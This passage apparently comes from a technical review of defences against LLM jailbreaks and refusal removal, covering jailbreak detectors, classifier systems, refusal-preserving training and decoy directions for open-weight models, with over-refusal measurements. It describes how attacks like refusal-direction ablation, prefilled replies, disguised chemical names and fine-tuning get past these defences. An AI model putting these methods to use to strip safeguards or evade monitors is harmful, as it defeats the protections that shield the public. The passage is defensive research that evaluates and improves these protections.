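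RTV detected some ordinary jailbreaks less accurately than JBShield did. The table gives detection accuracy in per cent for 50 prompts of each standard jailbreak type and 164 of the prompts designed against JBShield.

| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98 | 88 |
| AutoDAN | 97 | 72 |
| PAIR | 77 | 58 |
| Designed to beat JBShield | about 0 | 100 |

JBShield had an advantage on the standard attacks because its operators calibrate it with 30 examples of each type and need to know which type to expect. Even so, RTV missed 42% of the PAIR prompts. Anyone with a chat account could attempt PAIR, since it needs no access to the weights. Developers have to test a detector against both kinds of attack, because one that withstands a demanding white-box attack can still fail against PAIR.

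### Detectors that use other internal signals

A developer might try to avoid these problems with a detector that reads something other than the refusal feature. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use different signals. HiddenDetect compares activations with a vector built from words common in refusals. SaP learns the boundaries of a safe region at one layer. HSF runs a small classifier on the last layer's activations. GradSafe uses gradients, which measure how the model's error would change if its weights changed slightly.

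The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. They then ran a separate attack against each detector, giving the attacker full access to the model and the detector. They ran the same kind of test on their own detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK). The table shows the percentage of attack prompts that each detector caught.

| Detector | Llama-2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
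|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4 | 0 |
| SaP | 0 | 0 |
| HSF | 28 | 0 |
| GradSafe | 12 | 0 |
| MTK | 76 | 85 |

HiddenDetect caught 83% of GCG prompts in another test, so an evaluator who used only those prompts would have missed almost all of the problem. The other three existing detectors do not measure alignment with a refusal vector, but they did little better where HiddenDetect failed. Using a different signal does not help much if the attacker can manipulate that one too.

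MTK compares a prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts at every layer, sorts the reference prompts by distance, and records the positions of the nearest harmless ones. The nearest harmless prompt has position 1 if no harmful prompt is closer, and position 31 if 30 are. An outlier detector trained on harmless prompts then flags unusual sequences of positions across the layers. Jailbreaks often resemble harmful requests at some layers and harmless ones at others.

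These positions change in jumps, so an attacker cannot follow them smoothly towards a lower score. Zhang and colleagues used an approximation instead. This is a reasonable test, but it doesn't show whether MTK resisted the attack because its signal is hard to change or because the approximation was poor. With a better approximation, more attacks might get past MTK.

The paper's estimate of how many attacks beat both the model and the detector also depends on how often the two fail on the same prompts. It multiplies the attack's success rate against the model by the detector's miss rate. For MTK on Llama-2 7B, this gives 0.72 × 0.24 = 0.17. If the miss rate includes prompts that failed to jailbreak the model, the multiplication assumes that the two failures are independent, and the true figure could be as high as 0.24. The assumption hardly matters for HiddenDetect, which missed 96% of the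 prompts.

Detectors can also mistake harmless prompts for attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a shop owner asking which shoplifting methods to watch for. HSF flagged 32% of them, compared with 5% of ordinary prompts. SelfDefend, which uses a language model as a separate judge, caught 99% of jailbreaks but flagged 55% of these harmless prompts. Adding similar prompts to its training data reduced the false alarms to 26% without lowering detection. For SaP, the same change reduced false alarms from 3% to 1% but cut detection from 73% to 41%.

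### A detector with a secret key

Attackers can copy a detector if repeating its training produces a similar one. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, tried to prevent this by making the signal secret. The provider generates a random direction from a secret key, then fine-tunes the model so that its activations point along this direction during harmful replies and the opposite way during harmless ones. The detector measures the cosine similarity between the activations and the secret direction.

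Random directions in activation space are almost at right angles to each other, so an attacker who trains a copy with a different key gets a detector that reads a nearly unrelated direction. In the tests on Qwen2.5 7B, the attacker knew the whole method and could send the model unlimited prompts, but did not have the key or access to the detector's verdicts.

Aremu and colleagues adapted AutoDAN to evade a copy of each detector and then tried the prompts on the real one. With thresholds set for 1% false positives, 37% of the harmful replies escaped the watermark detector. The rates for detectors without a key were 79% for Qwen3Guard, 85% for Llama Guard 3 and 93% for an ordinary activation probe. (Qwen3Guard, like Llama Guard 3, is a separate model that classifies text.)

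Prompts from AutoDAN's original version, which uses no knowledge of the detector, escaped the ordinary probe 75% of the time. Practising on a copy of the probe raised that rate by 18 points. Against the watermark detector, the original version's prompts escaped 68% of the time, and practising on a copy with the wrong key lowered the rate to 37%. Knowing the method without the right key therefore did not help this attacker, and may have hurt it.

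But a sensible attacker would then use the original version, which escaped detection 68% of the time. It is therefore fairer to compare a miss rate of 68% for the watermark detector with at least 79% for the others, a much smaller advantage than in the adaptive results. The watermark detector also had the lowest miss rate on two of the other three standard attacks, and the ordinary probe did better on the third.

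The protection depends on keeping both the key and the verdicts secret. Prompts selected to evade a detector with a known key always evade it, because they were chosen for doing so. Aremu and colleagues did not test attackers who can query the real detector. If a provider blocks every flagged reply immediately, users can infer the verdict and use it to improve their prompts. A provider that only logs flagged replies reveals less, but the user still receives the harmful answer.

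Publishing the fine-tuned weights would probably also expose the key. Training makes harmful and harmless replies align with the secret direction in opposite ways, so the difference between their average activations might reveal that direction. Watermarking therefore suits a hosted model better than weights that anyone can download. It also slightly reduces the model's ability. The largest average loss on any of seven benchmarks was 2.2 percentage points, on a coding test.

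### When a detector switches refusal on

A detector can strengthen the model's tendency to refuse instead of blocking the prompt. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) built a system in which a linear probe runs once on the prompt. If the probe classifies the prompt as harmful, the system adds the refusal direction to the activations throughout the reply.

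The main test used Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model, which passes information along the text through a running internal state instead of attention. Against a fixed set of prompts that push the model to begin by agreeing, the gate reduced attack success from 98.0% to 5.0%. The average over three repeated runs was 3.3%. The gate did less well against prompts that assign the model a character, where attack success fell from 81.5% to 30.0%. Many of those replies opened with a disclaimer, and some then gave the harmful answer.

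Most of the protection came from the detector. Bosco and Srinivasan compared the gate with a system that sends a standard refusal whenever the same probe fires. Both reduced attack success to 0% in that comparison. On a difficult set of harmless prompts, the gate refused 46.3% and the standard-refusal system 47.5%, compared with 32.5% for the model alone. A developer considering such a gate should also test this simpler alternative, because steering activations adds complexity and may add no protection.

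The results against attackers who knew the defence were mixed. On Falcon-Mamba, the probe fired on all 100 optimised prompts, and only 1% of the attacks succeeded. In another test, attacks on the complete system raised the success rate from 3.7% to 15.3%. Attacks on a version that always added the refusal direction failed outright, which suggests that the successful attacks worked by fooling the detector. But always adding the direction is impractical, because it made Falcon-Mamba refuse 86% of harmless prompts that sounded risky, compared with 12% when the probe controlled the steering.

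Even an old, fixed jailbreak could defeat the probe. On RWKV-6, a model that does not use attention, the probe flagged every plain harmful request but none of the same requests inside a well-known role-play template. In several models, probes trained only on plain prompts made the opposite error and flagged every harmless request inside a jailbreak template, apparently because they had learned to recognise the template rather than the harm. Adding harmless requests in templates to the training data fixed this in most cases. An evaluator can check for both errors by putting harmful and harmless requests into the same templates.

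### Separate classifiers and checks on the reply

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers combine several of the measures that should weaken the shared-failure argument. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original system, which used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Both were separate from the chat model and were trained on synthetic examples based on written rules about permitted and prohibited content.

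Separate classifiers can still share a weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past the prompt classifier by scattering a harmful request through harmless material, and past the reply classifier by having the model disguise its answer, for instance with innocent names for chemicals. A classifier that reads only the reply may have no way to identify those chemicals.

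Disguises make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply. The difference between the two attacks worries the researchers because it suggests that attackers may find disguises that preserve more of the model's ability.

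They responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt while the model is writing. Testers tried to find a single jailbreak strategy for eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The new system's rate is about half the older one's, although two discoveries are too few for a precise comparison.

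The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair, so Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. This first classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% of the traffic to the more accurate one. This has the same logical form as JBShield's rule. The system blocks an exchange only if both classifiers flag it, so an attacker who can evade the first does not have to evade the second.

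The threshold makes this less of a problem than it was for JBShield. The first classifier only selects exchanges for a second one to check, so it can flag many harmless exchanges without refusing them. The researchers set it to flag the vast majority of their known attacks. Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. A developer of a similar system should measure how many successful attacks the first classifier misses, because the second can't correct those errors.

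The final version uses an activation probe in the first stage and combines a probe with a separate classifier in the second. The probe was trained on harmful exchanges, not refusals, and it and the separate classifier each seemed to catch attacks that the other missed. A developer needs this kind of evidence before treating two detectors as complementary. However, the evidence came from a fixed collection of jailbreaks, and an attacker who targets both detectors might find more attacks that both miss.

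Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in shadow deployment, where it classified real traffic without affecting users. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the original system, and cost less than a fortieth as much to run as the exchange classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that consistently produced detailed answers to all eight questions.

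The testers could adapt their prompts to the system's responses, so this was a harder test than replaying old jailbreaks. Unlike the white-box attackers of JBShield and RTV, however, they did not have the weights and could not calculate the detector's score. Nobody in the bounty programme got the two-stage version without probes to answer all eight questions in detail either, but expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

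## Training a model to refuse without the feature

Adding a detector doesn't make the model's own refusals any harder to suppress. Developers can also retrain the model, but training on more ordinary refusals mostly strengthens the feature that attacks already target. Several newer methods therefore disable the feature during training, so that the model can produce the refusals in the training data only by learning a mechanism that doesn't depend on it.

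### Ablating one direction during training

In adversarial training, a developer usually searches for a change to the prompt or the activations that makes the model give a harmful answer, then trains the model to refuse despite that change. The search needs a lot of compute. R2D2, which searches with GCG, runs the model forward 2,566 times for every update to its weights. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), by Yu and colleagues, avoids the search. Successful prompt attacks tend to lower the refusal feature, so ReFAT ablates the feature during training as a stand-in for all of them.

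The training data consist of 5,000 harmful requests with refusals, 5,000 harmless requests with helpful answers, and 150 harmless but risky-sounding prompts from XSTest. Training then works as follows:

1. Every four updates, run the current model on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and compute a new difference in means for each layer.
2. For about half of the batches, chosen at random, remove this direction from the activations on harmful requests in roughly the last three-quarters of the layers. Train the model to write the refusal anyway. For the other batches, train it on the same kind of refusal with the activations unchanged.
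3. Train the model on the harmless requests without any ablation.

The developer should re-estimate the refusal direction regularly because training changes the activations. If the developer kept removing the original direction, the model could carry the same signal along a slightly different one and satisfy the training objective without learning a new way to refuse. After training, the model runs without ablation.

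The table gives attack success rates in per cent before and after ReFAT.

| Attack | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 → 7.6 | 41.1 → 5.8 | 28.7 → 5.2 |
| Ablation | 53.3 → 10.4 | 85.6 → 21.1 | 92.8 → 18.8 |
| GCG | 27.1 → 13.3 | 63.5 → 16.6 | 61.4 → 11.6 |
| PAIR | 29.9 → 11.5 | 69.7 → 21.8 | 38.4 → 8.8 |
| AutoDAN | 2.1 → 0.9 | 77.4 → 28.5 | 13.0 → 6.5 |
| HumanJailbreaks | 7.1 → 5.5 | 72.9 → 6.5 | 26.2 → 9.9 |

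After Llama-3 8B was trained to refuse with the feature ablated, ablation raised its rate of harmful answers by less than three percentage points. When the model was trained on the same refusals without ablation, the ablation attack still succeeded 50.8% of the time, so the improvement came from disabling the feature during training and not from the extra examples.

ReFAT's advantage over other adversarial training methods is smaller against prompt attacks. Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for harmful changes to the activations, and continuous adversarial training (CAT) does the same for the numerical inputs. On Llama-3 8B, GCG succeeded on 9.1% of requests after LAT, 11.8% after CAT and 13.3% after ReFAT, but ReFAT did better against PAIR. ReFAT also needs only 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per update, while LAT and CAT need 11 of each.

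Yu and colleagues also argue that ablation comes close to the worst possible change to the activations. They ranked the refusal vector against 99 random vectors of the same length by how much each reduced the model's preference for refusing. Refusal vectors from the last few layers ranked near the top. This is weak evidence for a worst case, because random vectors are almost at right angles to anything connected with refusal. A gradient-based search might find a more damaging change.

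Ablation still affected how the retrained Llama-3 8B began its replies. When asked how to steal someone's identity, the original model under ablation made a playful remark and then listed the steps. The retrained model also began playfully, but then refused. Its refusals no longer seem to depend on the first few words of the reply.

Some GCG prompts still worked, especially when they led the model to answer in Italian or slang. In one case, the model apologised in Italian and then supplied code for getting past a website's security checks. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating the feature from more varied instructions.

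Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official implementation and they could not reliably reproduce its results. The original figures may still be correct, but a developer should repeat the ablation test before relying on the method.

They instead tested a related method, DeepRefusal, which Xie and colleagues published in 2025. DeepRefusal estimates the refusal direction once, before training, and then ablates it at random layers and tokens. It also trains the model to refuse after a reply has begun with compliant words. Across five models and six prompt attacks, it reduced the average attack success rate from about 28% to 3.3%.

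DeepRefusal was less reliable against ablation. On Llama-3 8B, the attack succeeded on 16.0% of requests when it ablated the difference-in-means direction and 37.5% when it ablated an optimised one. This may be because DeepRefusal trains against a fixed direction, so the model could have learned to refuse along a different one that an attacker can then find. Coalson and Hong were testing a competitor to their own method, so these results also need confirmation.

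### Ablating every direction found so far

If training blocks only one direction at a time, the model can go back to an earlier one. Coalson and Hong prevent this in fail-closed training by keeping every direction they have found blocked. Each round has three steps:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing. The search starts from the difference in means and improves it with the optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues.
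2. Add the direction to the list and remove all the listed directions from the activations on harmful requests, at every layer and token.
3. Train the model to refuse under this ablation, while keeping its behaviour on harmless requests close to the original.

The projection that removes several directions at once is

x′ = x − QQᵀx

The columns of Q have length 1, lie at right angles to each other and span the directions on the list. Qᵀx gives the activation's component along each column, and multiplying by Q turns these components back into a vector. In the earlier three-dimensional example, Q has the columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the projection sets the first two entries of an activation to zero.

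The training data contain 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones, including 200 from XSTest. The original model writes nearly all the target answers, because refusals from another model would also teach the new model a different style. On harmless requests, training ablates nothing and penalises any difference between the new model's predictions and the original's. Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds and kept the version that resisted attacks best on a separate set of prompts.

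Across the five models and six prompt attacks, average attack success was 1.6%. With LAT it was 2.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR searched for new prompts against each retrained model, which is a harder test than reusing old ones. The clearest exception was FlipAttack, which still succeeded on 21.5% of requests to Gemma-2 9B, down from 82.0%.

Ablating all the earlier directions seems to matter. On Gemma-2 2B, a version that ablated only the latest direction had about five times the attack success rate of the full method. Most of the improvement came in the first seven rounds, when the average success rate of four attacks fell from 54.8% to 1.2%.

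The result was similar on the newer Granite-4.1 8B, where average attack success fell from 46.0% to 1.9%, compared with 0.7% for DeepRefusal. The GCG test used only 50 requests.

### Attackers with more access than a prompt

Some attackers can write the beginning of the model's reply as well as the prompt. Coalson and Hong started each reply with 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue. Fail-closed training reduced this attack's average success rate, over all five models and the different lengths, from 49.6% to 21.7%. But on Llama-3 8B the rate remained between 83.5% and 87.5%, even though the six prompt attacks averaged only 0.5% on the same model. Its new ways of refusing may act mainly before the reply begins. A developer whose service lets users prefill replies should test this attack separately.

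Attackers can also try many random variations of one request, such as shuffled letters and odd capitalisation. When they made 7,200 attempts per request, the training reduced their success rate from 98% to 14% on Llama-2 7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma-2 2B. The rates after training are still much higher than the averages for the main attacks, so a low success rate on a standard benchmark doesn't mean that persistent users will fail.

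An attacker with access to the activations can ablate a direction directly. The table gives attack success on four models, in per cent, averaged over separate attacks with the difference in means and an optimised direction.

| Training | Average success under ablation |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4 |
| Fail-closed training | 2.5 |
| CAT | 5.5 |
| DeepRefusal | 11.9 |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 12.1 |
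| LAT | 22.4 |

CAT came second in this comparison even though it never ablates the refusal direction during training, so other kinds of adversarial training can also make a model more resistant to ablation. However, Yu and colleagues had measured an attack success rate of 36.5% for their own CAT version of Llama-3 8B, far above the rates in this comparison, so the result also depends on the training run and the form of ablation.

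Coalson and Hong also switched off individual neurons that were important on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. Three of the four original models reached an attack success rate of at least 85% while losing less than 8% of their accuracy on general tests. The retrained models lost about 19% before reaching that rate. Refusal was apparently harder to separate from other abilities in the retrained models, but Coalson and Hong identified refusals by their opening words and could have miscounted some replies.

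The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully explain why the method works. They also did not test it on reasoning models, where refusal may depend on mechanisms that a direction doesn't capture.

### Training on longer refusals

A developer can also leave the feature alone and change what the model says when it refuses. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suggest that short, repetitive refusals concentrate the refusal signal in one direction. This resembles Labunets's hypothesis about repeated opening words, but their defence changes the whole reply. Their extended refusals give a neutral overview of the topic, decline the request and then explain why it would be wrong to help.

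The researchers used GPT-4o to write these refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts, and added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and two small Qwen2.5 models on this mixture, then abliterated them. They tried every candidate direction and chose the one that reduced refusals most while leaving at least 70% of the replies coherent. After abliteration, the original models refused 13.6% to 20.7% of 550 harmful questions, compared with 90.9% to 96.7% for the retrained models.

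Retraining lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. Abliteration then damaged some retrained models more than it damaged the originals. The retrained Llama-2 7B's score fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, and about 11% of its replies became incoherent. The retrained Qwen2.5 3B lost only half a point and still refused 90.9% of the questions, so it did not keep refusing merely because removing its refusals would have broken the model.

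The experiment had no comparison model trained on short refusals to the same prompts, so it does not show whether the longer wording was responsible. Such a control matters because Yu and colleagues found that ordinary refusal training alone halved the success of ablation on Gemma 7B, although it helped Llama-3 8B very little.

The scoring may also have overcounted refusals. A judge model classified each reply as safe or unsafe, and Abu Shairah and colleagues counted the safe ones as refusals. A reply from an abliterated model that gave only the neutral overview could therefore count as a refusal.

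### Tying refusal to harmfulness

Some attacks suppress the model's refusal signal but leave its harmfulness signal active. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a coupling method of the same name, which trains the model to activate both signals whenever a request is harmful. The paper considers only attackers limited to sending prompts.

They first measured the two signals in Llama-3.1 8B under three kinds of jailbreak. A role-play template suppressed refusal while harmfulness stayed active. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, suppressed both. PAIR prompts made the harmfulness signal negative and succeeded even though refusal stayed active. The PAIR result is surprising because studies by Yu and colleagues and by Coalson and Hong had found that PAIR lowers the refusal feature in other models. The difference may come from the model or the layer.

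The harmfulness signal often came back while the model was writing a harmful answer. HARC therefore uses four directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal in both the prompt and the first 32 tokens of the reply. For a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

penalty = max(0, m − h) + max(0, m − r)

Here h and r are the activations' cosine similarities with the harmfulness and refusal directions, and m is the target minimum for both. If m is 0.3, h is 0.4 and r is 0.1, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.2, so training raises the refusal signal. On harmless prompts, training penalises either similarity when it is above zero. The same rules apply to the reply. Two further terms train the model to write refusals and keep its predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's.

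Average success over four prompt attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama-3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen2.5 7B. The main exception was CodeAttack, whose success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% on Qwen. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC helps less here because it amplifies a signal the model already has, and these models barely represent CodeAttack prompts as harmful. Training on harmful requests hidden in code might help.

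Fine-tuning on the same data without the coupling terms left average success at 15.7% for Llama and 25.7% for Qwen, which suggests that coupling helps. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of coupling, because HARC also has the term that preserves behaviour on harmless prompts.

HARC aligned the harmfulness and refusal directions more closely in the trained layers. This could make it harder for a prompt to suppress one without the other, but it might also let an attacker with access to the activations weaken both by ablating a single direction. HARC is not suited to stopping that attacker anyway. Chua and colleagues found that someone with the weights could undo it by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples. They did not test prompt attacks designed with knowledge of how HARC links the two directions.

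### Keeping activations steady in reasoning models

A prompt can weaken refusal at more points when the model writes a chain of thought. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) train a model to process a disguised harmful request as if the user had stated it plainly.

Each training pair contains a plain request and a jailbreak version of it. The two prompts end with the same few template tokens, usually about six, at the point where the model starts its reply or reasoning. Activation consistency training (ACT) compares the activations at these tokens in every layer:

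loss = sum of (activation on the jailbreak − original activation on the plain request)²

If the plain request gives an activation of (4, 3) and the jailbreak gives (1, 2), the loss for that token and layer is 3² + 1² = 10. Training reduces the difference, so the jailbreak should trigger the same refusal as the plain request. This works only if the original model refuses the plain request. The method needs no examples of reasoning or refusals, and training used only about 100 jailbreak pairs and 100 ordinary instructions per model.

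The researchers tested five reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B. Fixed jailbreaks succeeded on at most 4% of requests for four of the five. They also used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each target model. These attackers succeeded almost 100% of the time against every undefended model but close to 0% of the time against three of the models with ACT. Training a model instead to reproduce its full response to the plain request, including the chain of thought, was less reliable against the same kind of attacker.

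The model retrained with ACT also refused in its final answer when Shah and colleagues replaced its chain of thought with a compliant one from the undefended model. This is encouraging, because refusal in reasoning models can depend heavily on the chain of thought.

But ACT does not seem to give the model a second way to refuse. Shah and colleagues found that adding a single direction to the original model's activations makes it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting the same direction from the retrained model's activations makes it comply. The training apparently helps the model keep its refusal signal active under attack. This is useful for a hosted model, but it offers little protection against someone who can edit the activations.

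### What the methods cost in over-refusal

The table gives the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that the models answered before and after training.

| Method | Models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | Llama-3 8B | 97.2 | 97.6 |
| ReFAT | Mistral 7B | 92.4 | 88.4 |
| ReFAT | Gemma 7B | 89.2 | 88.7 |
| Fail-closed training | Average of five | 92.4 | 79.6 |
| DeepRefusal | Average of the same five | 92.4 | 59.6 |
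| HARC | Llama-3.1 8B | 89.1 | 96.5 |
| HARC | Qwen2.5 7B | 90.9 | 97.4 |

Coalson and Hong report that their models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts on average, compared with about 95% for the original models. But the 88.5% figure combines XSTest with ordinary Alpaca instructions, of which their models answered 97.5%. After fail-closed training, XSTest compliance fell from 72% to 46% for Llama-2 7B and from 100% to 76% for Gemma-2 9B, but rose slightly for Qwen2.5 14B.

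The methods cannot be ranked from this table, because the studies used different models, prompts and ways of recognising refusals. Coalson and Hong used only 50 XSTest prompts, so each prompt accounts for two percentage points of a model's rate. The training data for ReFAT and fail-closed training included other XSTest prompts, which may have made the test easier. HARC took its harmless training prompts from a general conversation dataset, so its improvement is less likely to come from practice on similar questions.

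Abu Shairah and colleagues did not test extended refusals on harmless prompts that sound risky, so over-refusal remains an open question for that method. Shah and colleagues report that models trained with ACT score a few points lower on MMLU than the original models. But MMLU contains few prompts that resemble a jailbreak, and ACT's harmless training examples are plain instructions. A developer using ACT should therefore also test harmless requests that use role-play or elaborate framing, in case the model has learned to refuse the framing itself.

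### Telling a second mechanism from one that has moved

A model can learn to refuse with its original direction removed in two ways. It may develop a second mechanism alongside the first, or it may move the same mechanism to a new direction. Suppose an evaluator estimates one direction before training and another afterwards, then removes them separately and together. Simple versions of the possible outcomes would look like this:

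| What training did | Old direction removed | New direction removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left refusal unchanged, so both directions are the same | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Moved refusal to the new direction | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Added a second mechanism | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |

An evaluator who removes only the old direction cannot tell whether training moved the refusal mechanism or added another one. The evaluator has to estimate the direction again on the finished model, preferably by more than one method.

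After fail-closed training, attacks on Llama-3 8B succeeded 1% of the time with all ten directions removed. This is not strong evidence of another mechanism, because Coalson and Hong had trained the model to refuse under almost exactly that condition. Removing a single optimised direction raised attack success to 17%, so the ten directions probably did not cover everything the finished model relied on. This was still far below the original model's 93%, so most refusals no longer depended on any one direction that the researchers found.

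Extended refusals raise a different problem, because the refusal mechanism may have moved to a later token. An ordinary model starts refusing immediately, so evaluators can measure the decision well at the end of the prompt. A model trained on extended refusals writes an overview first, and may not represent the refusal strongly until it is about to refuse. Abu Shairah and colleagues estimated their directions from the prompt. An evaluator should also compare activations just before the explicit refusal, where an attacker might find a more effective direction.

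Prompt attacks can also help show whether a model refuses without the original feature. If a jailbreak lowers the feature to its level on harmless prompts and the model still refuses, something else must be producing the refusal. If the feature stays high, training may only have made it harder to suppress. The evaluator therefore needs to measure the feature's activation on failed attacks as well as successful ones.

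Restoring the refusal feature can show whether a remaining weakness depends on it. Coalson and Hong did this with a version of Gemma-2 9B that had learned to refuse after harmful openings. FlipAttack lowered the model's refusal feature by 96.4% and succeeded on 82% of requests. Restoring the feature reduced the success rate to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. The model therefore still depended on the original kind of signal, despite its additional training.

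## Protecting refusal in weights that anyone can download

Retraining can make refusal harder to remove, but anyone who downloads the retrained weights can keep attacking them in private for as long as they like. When the developer of a hosted model discovers a weakness, it can block an account, change a detector or withdraw the model. A developer that has published the weights can't do this for copies that others have downloaded. Attackers can also run their copies without any external detector, so the defence has to be in the weights at release and withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet.

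Some researchers try to keep refusal working in models whose weights anyone can download. Others accept that attackers will remove it and try to limit what the model can then provide.

### Hiding the refusal direction behind a decoy

Abliteration works only if the attacker can estimate the refusal direction, usually as a difference in means. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) try to make that estimate wrong in *Decoy Direction Optimization*. Their method leaves the refusal mechanism in place and adds a stronger signal that also separates harmful prompts from harmless ones but plays no part in refusal. An attacker who compares the two groups of prompts then finds mostly the decoy and removes it instead of the refusal direction.

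The method rewrites a few neurons in the model's MLP components, choosing ones that contribute little to the output. In Llama-3 8B, one neuron in each of nine layers is enough. Each rewritten neuron measures the component a along the refusal direction and writes along a decoy direction at right angles to it. The amount it writes is

decoy = s × βa² × σ(βa)

Here s and β are positive constants, and the function σ rises from 0 for very negative inputs to 1 for very positive ones. If s and β are both 1, a component of 5 produces a decoy of about 24.8, a component of 1 produces 0.7, and a component of −5 produces 0.2. The decoy is therefore strong on harmful prompts and almost absent on harmless ones.

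Muhamed and colleagues then adjust the decoy directions so that a simulated ablation changes the model's output as little as possible. This step is essential because, with random decoy directions, ablation still succeeded 72.3% of the time on Llama-3 8B. One run leaves all the other weights unchanged and takes about two minutes on a single data-centre GPU, although the researchers made 30 runs per model to choose the settings.

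They also prove an upper limit on the overlap between the attacker's direction and the refusal direction. The limit is the refusal signal in the attacker's comparison, divided by the amount by which the decoy exceeds everything else in that comparison. Suppose the attacker's difference in means is 7 along the refusal direction, 24 along the decoy, and zero in every other direction. The limit is then 7 ÷ (24 − 7) = 0.41. The difference has length 25, so the attacker's unit direction is (0.28, 0.96) and the actual overlap is 0.28.

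A small overlap does not guarantee that refusal survives. If the attacker ablates (0.28, 0.96) from the activation (7, 0), which has the refusal signal without the decoy, 6.45 of the 7 remains. But the same ablation reduces (7, 24), which has both signals, to (0, 0). Ablating an exact difference in means removes the whole average difference at that point in the model, including the part due to refusal. Whether the model still refuses depends on how both signals change from layer to layer while the ablation is active. The bound does not cover those changes, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

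An attacker can also remove several directions, and a defender can respond with several decoys. But if the decoys' total strength is fixed, adding more makes each one weaker. Increasing the number of decoys per layer from one to four raised the success rate from 10% to 27% for attacks that remove a single direction, but lowered it from 5% to 2% for attacks that remove 16.

### Retesting the trained defences

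Muhamed and colleagues tested several published defences on Llama-3 8B against the same attacks. Besides ReFAT and LAT, the defences included Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to divert its activations from their usual path on harmful content, and RepBend, which extends that method.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent. Standard ablation removes one estimated direction at each layer. The Heretic column gives the highest rate among the 200 weight edits that the tool tried. The re-estimation column gives the highest rate among up to eight rounds of ablating the model and estimating the direction again. The last column gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered before any attack.

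| Defence | Standard ablation | Heretic | Re-estimation | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | 73 | 94.8 |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 | 95.6 |
| LAT | 6.8 | 82.3 | – | 20.8 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 | 60.4 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 | 98.4 |
| One decoy per layer | 1.8 | 18.0 | – | 91.6 |
| Eight decoys per layer | 0.1 | 22.7 | 65 | 94.0 |

A developer who tested only standard ablation would have considered all of these defences successful, but Heretic removed refusal from the LAT and ReFAT models almost as easily as from the original. ReFAT's result under standard ablation is also less impressive than it looks, because one round of ablation cut the model's MT-Bench score for conversation from 7.37 to 2.46 out of 10, and many of its replies were probably too poor to count as harmful answers. Yu and colleagues had reported much less over-refusal for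 their own ReFAT version of Llama-3 8B, so the version tested here may not represent the method at its best.

The re-estimation results are the most worrying. The best defence reduced the worst case only from 73% to 58%. The version with eight decoys reached 65% in the fifth round, and a version with different settings reached 75% in the eighth round, although its MT-Bench score had fallen to 2.95 by then. These results are not directly comparable with the ablation and Heretic figures, which are averages over three judges, because only Llama Guard 2 scored them.

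Each round takes about two minutes, so the decoys delayed the attacker by roughly ten minutes. They also made the attack do more damage to the model's capabilities. After the attack, the model with decoys scored 6.17 on MT-Bench at 65% success, whereas the undefended model scored 7.47 at 73% success. An attacker who wants a capable model would notice the difference, but might still find the result useful.

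These tests exclude two easy ways around the decoys, which are fine-tuning the model and using the checkpoint from before the decoys were added. Fine-tuning can remove ordinary refusals within minutes, and because it doesn't estimate the refusal direction, decoys that mislead such an estimate may do nothing against it. With the original checkpoint, an attacker could compare the two sets of weights to find the rewritten neurons, or abliterate the original instead.

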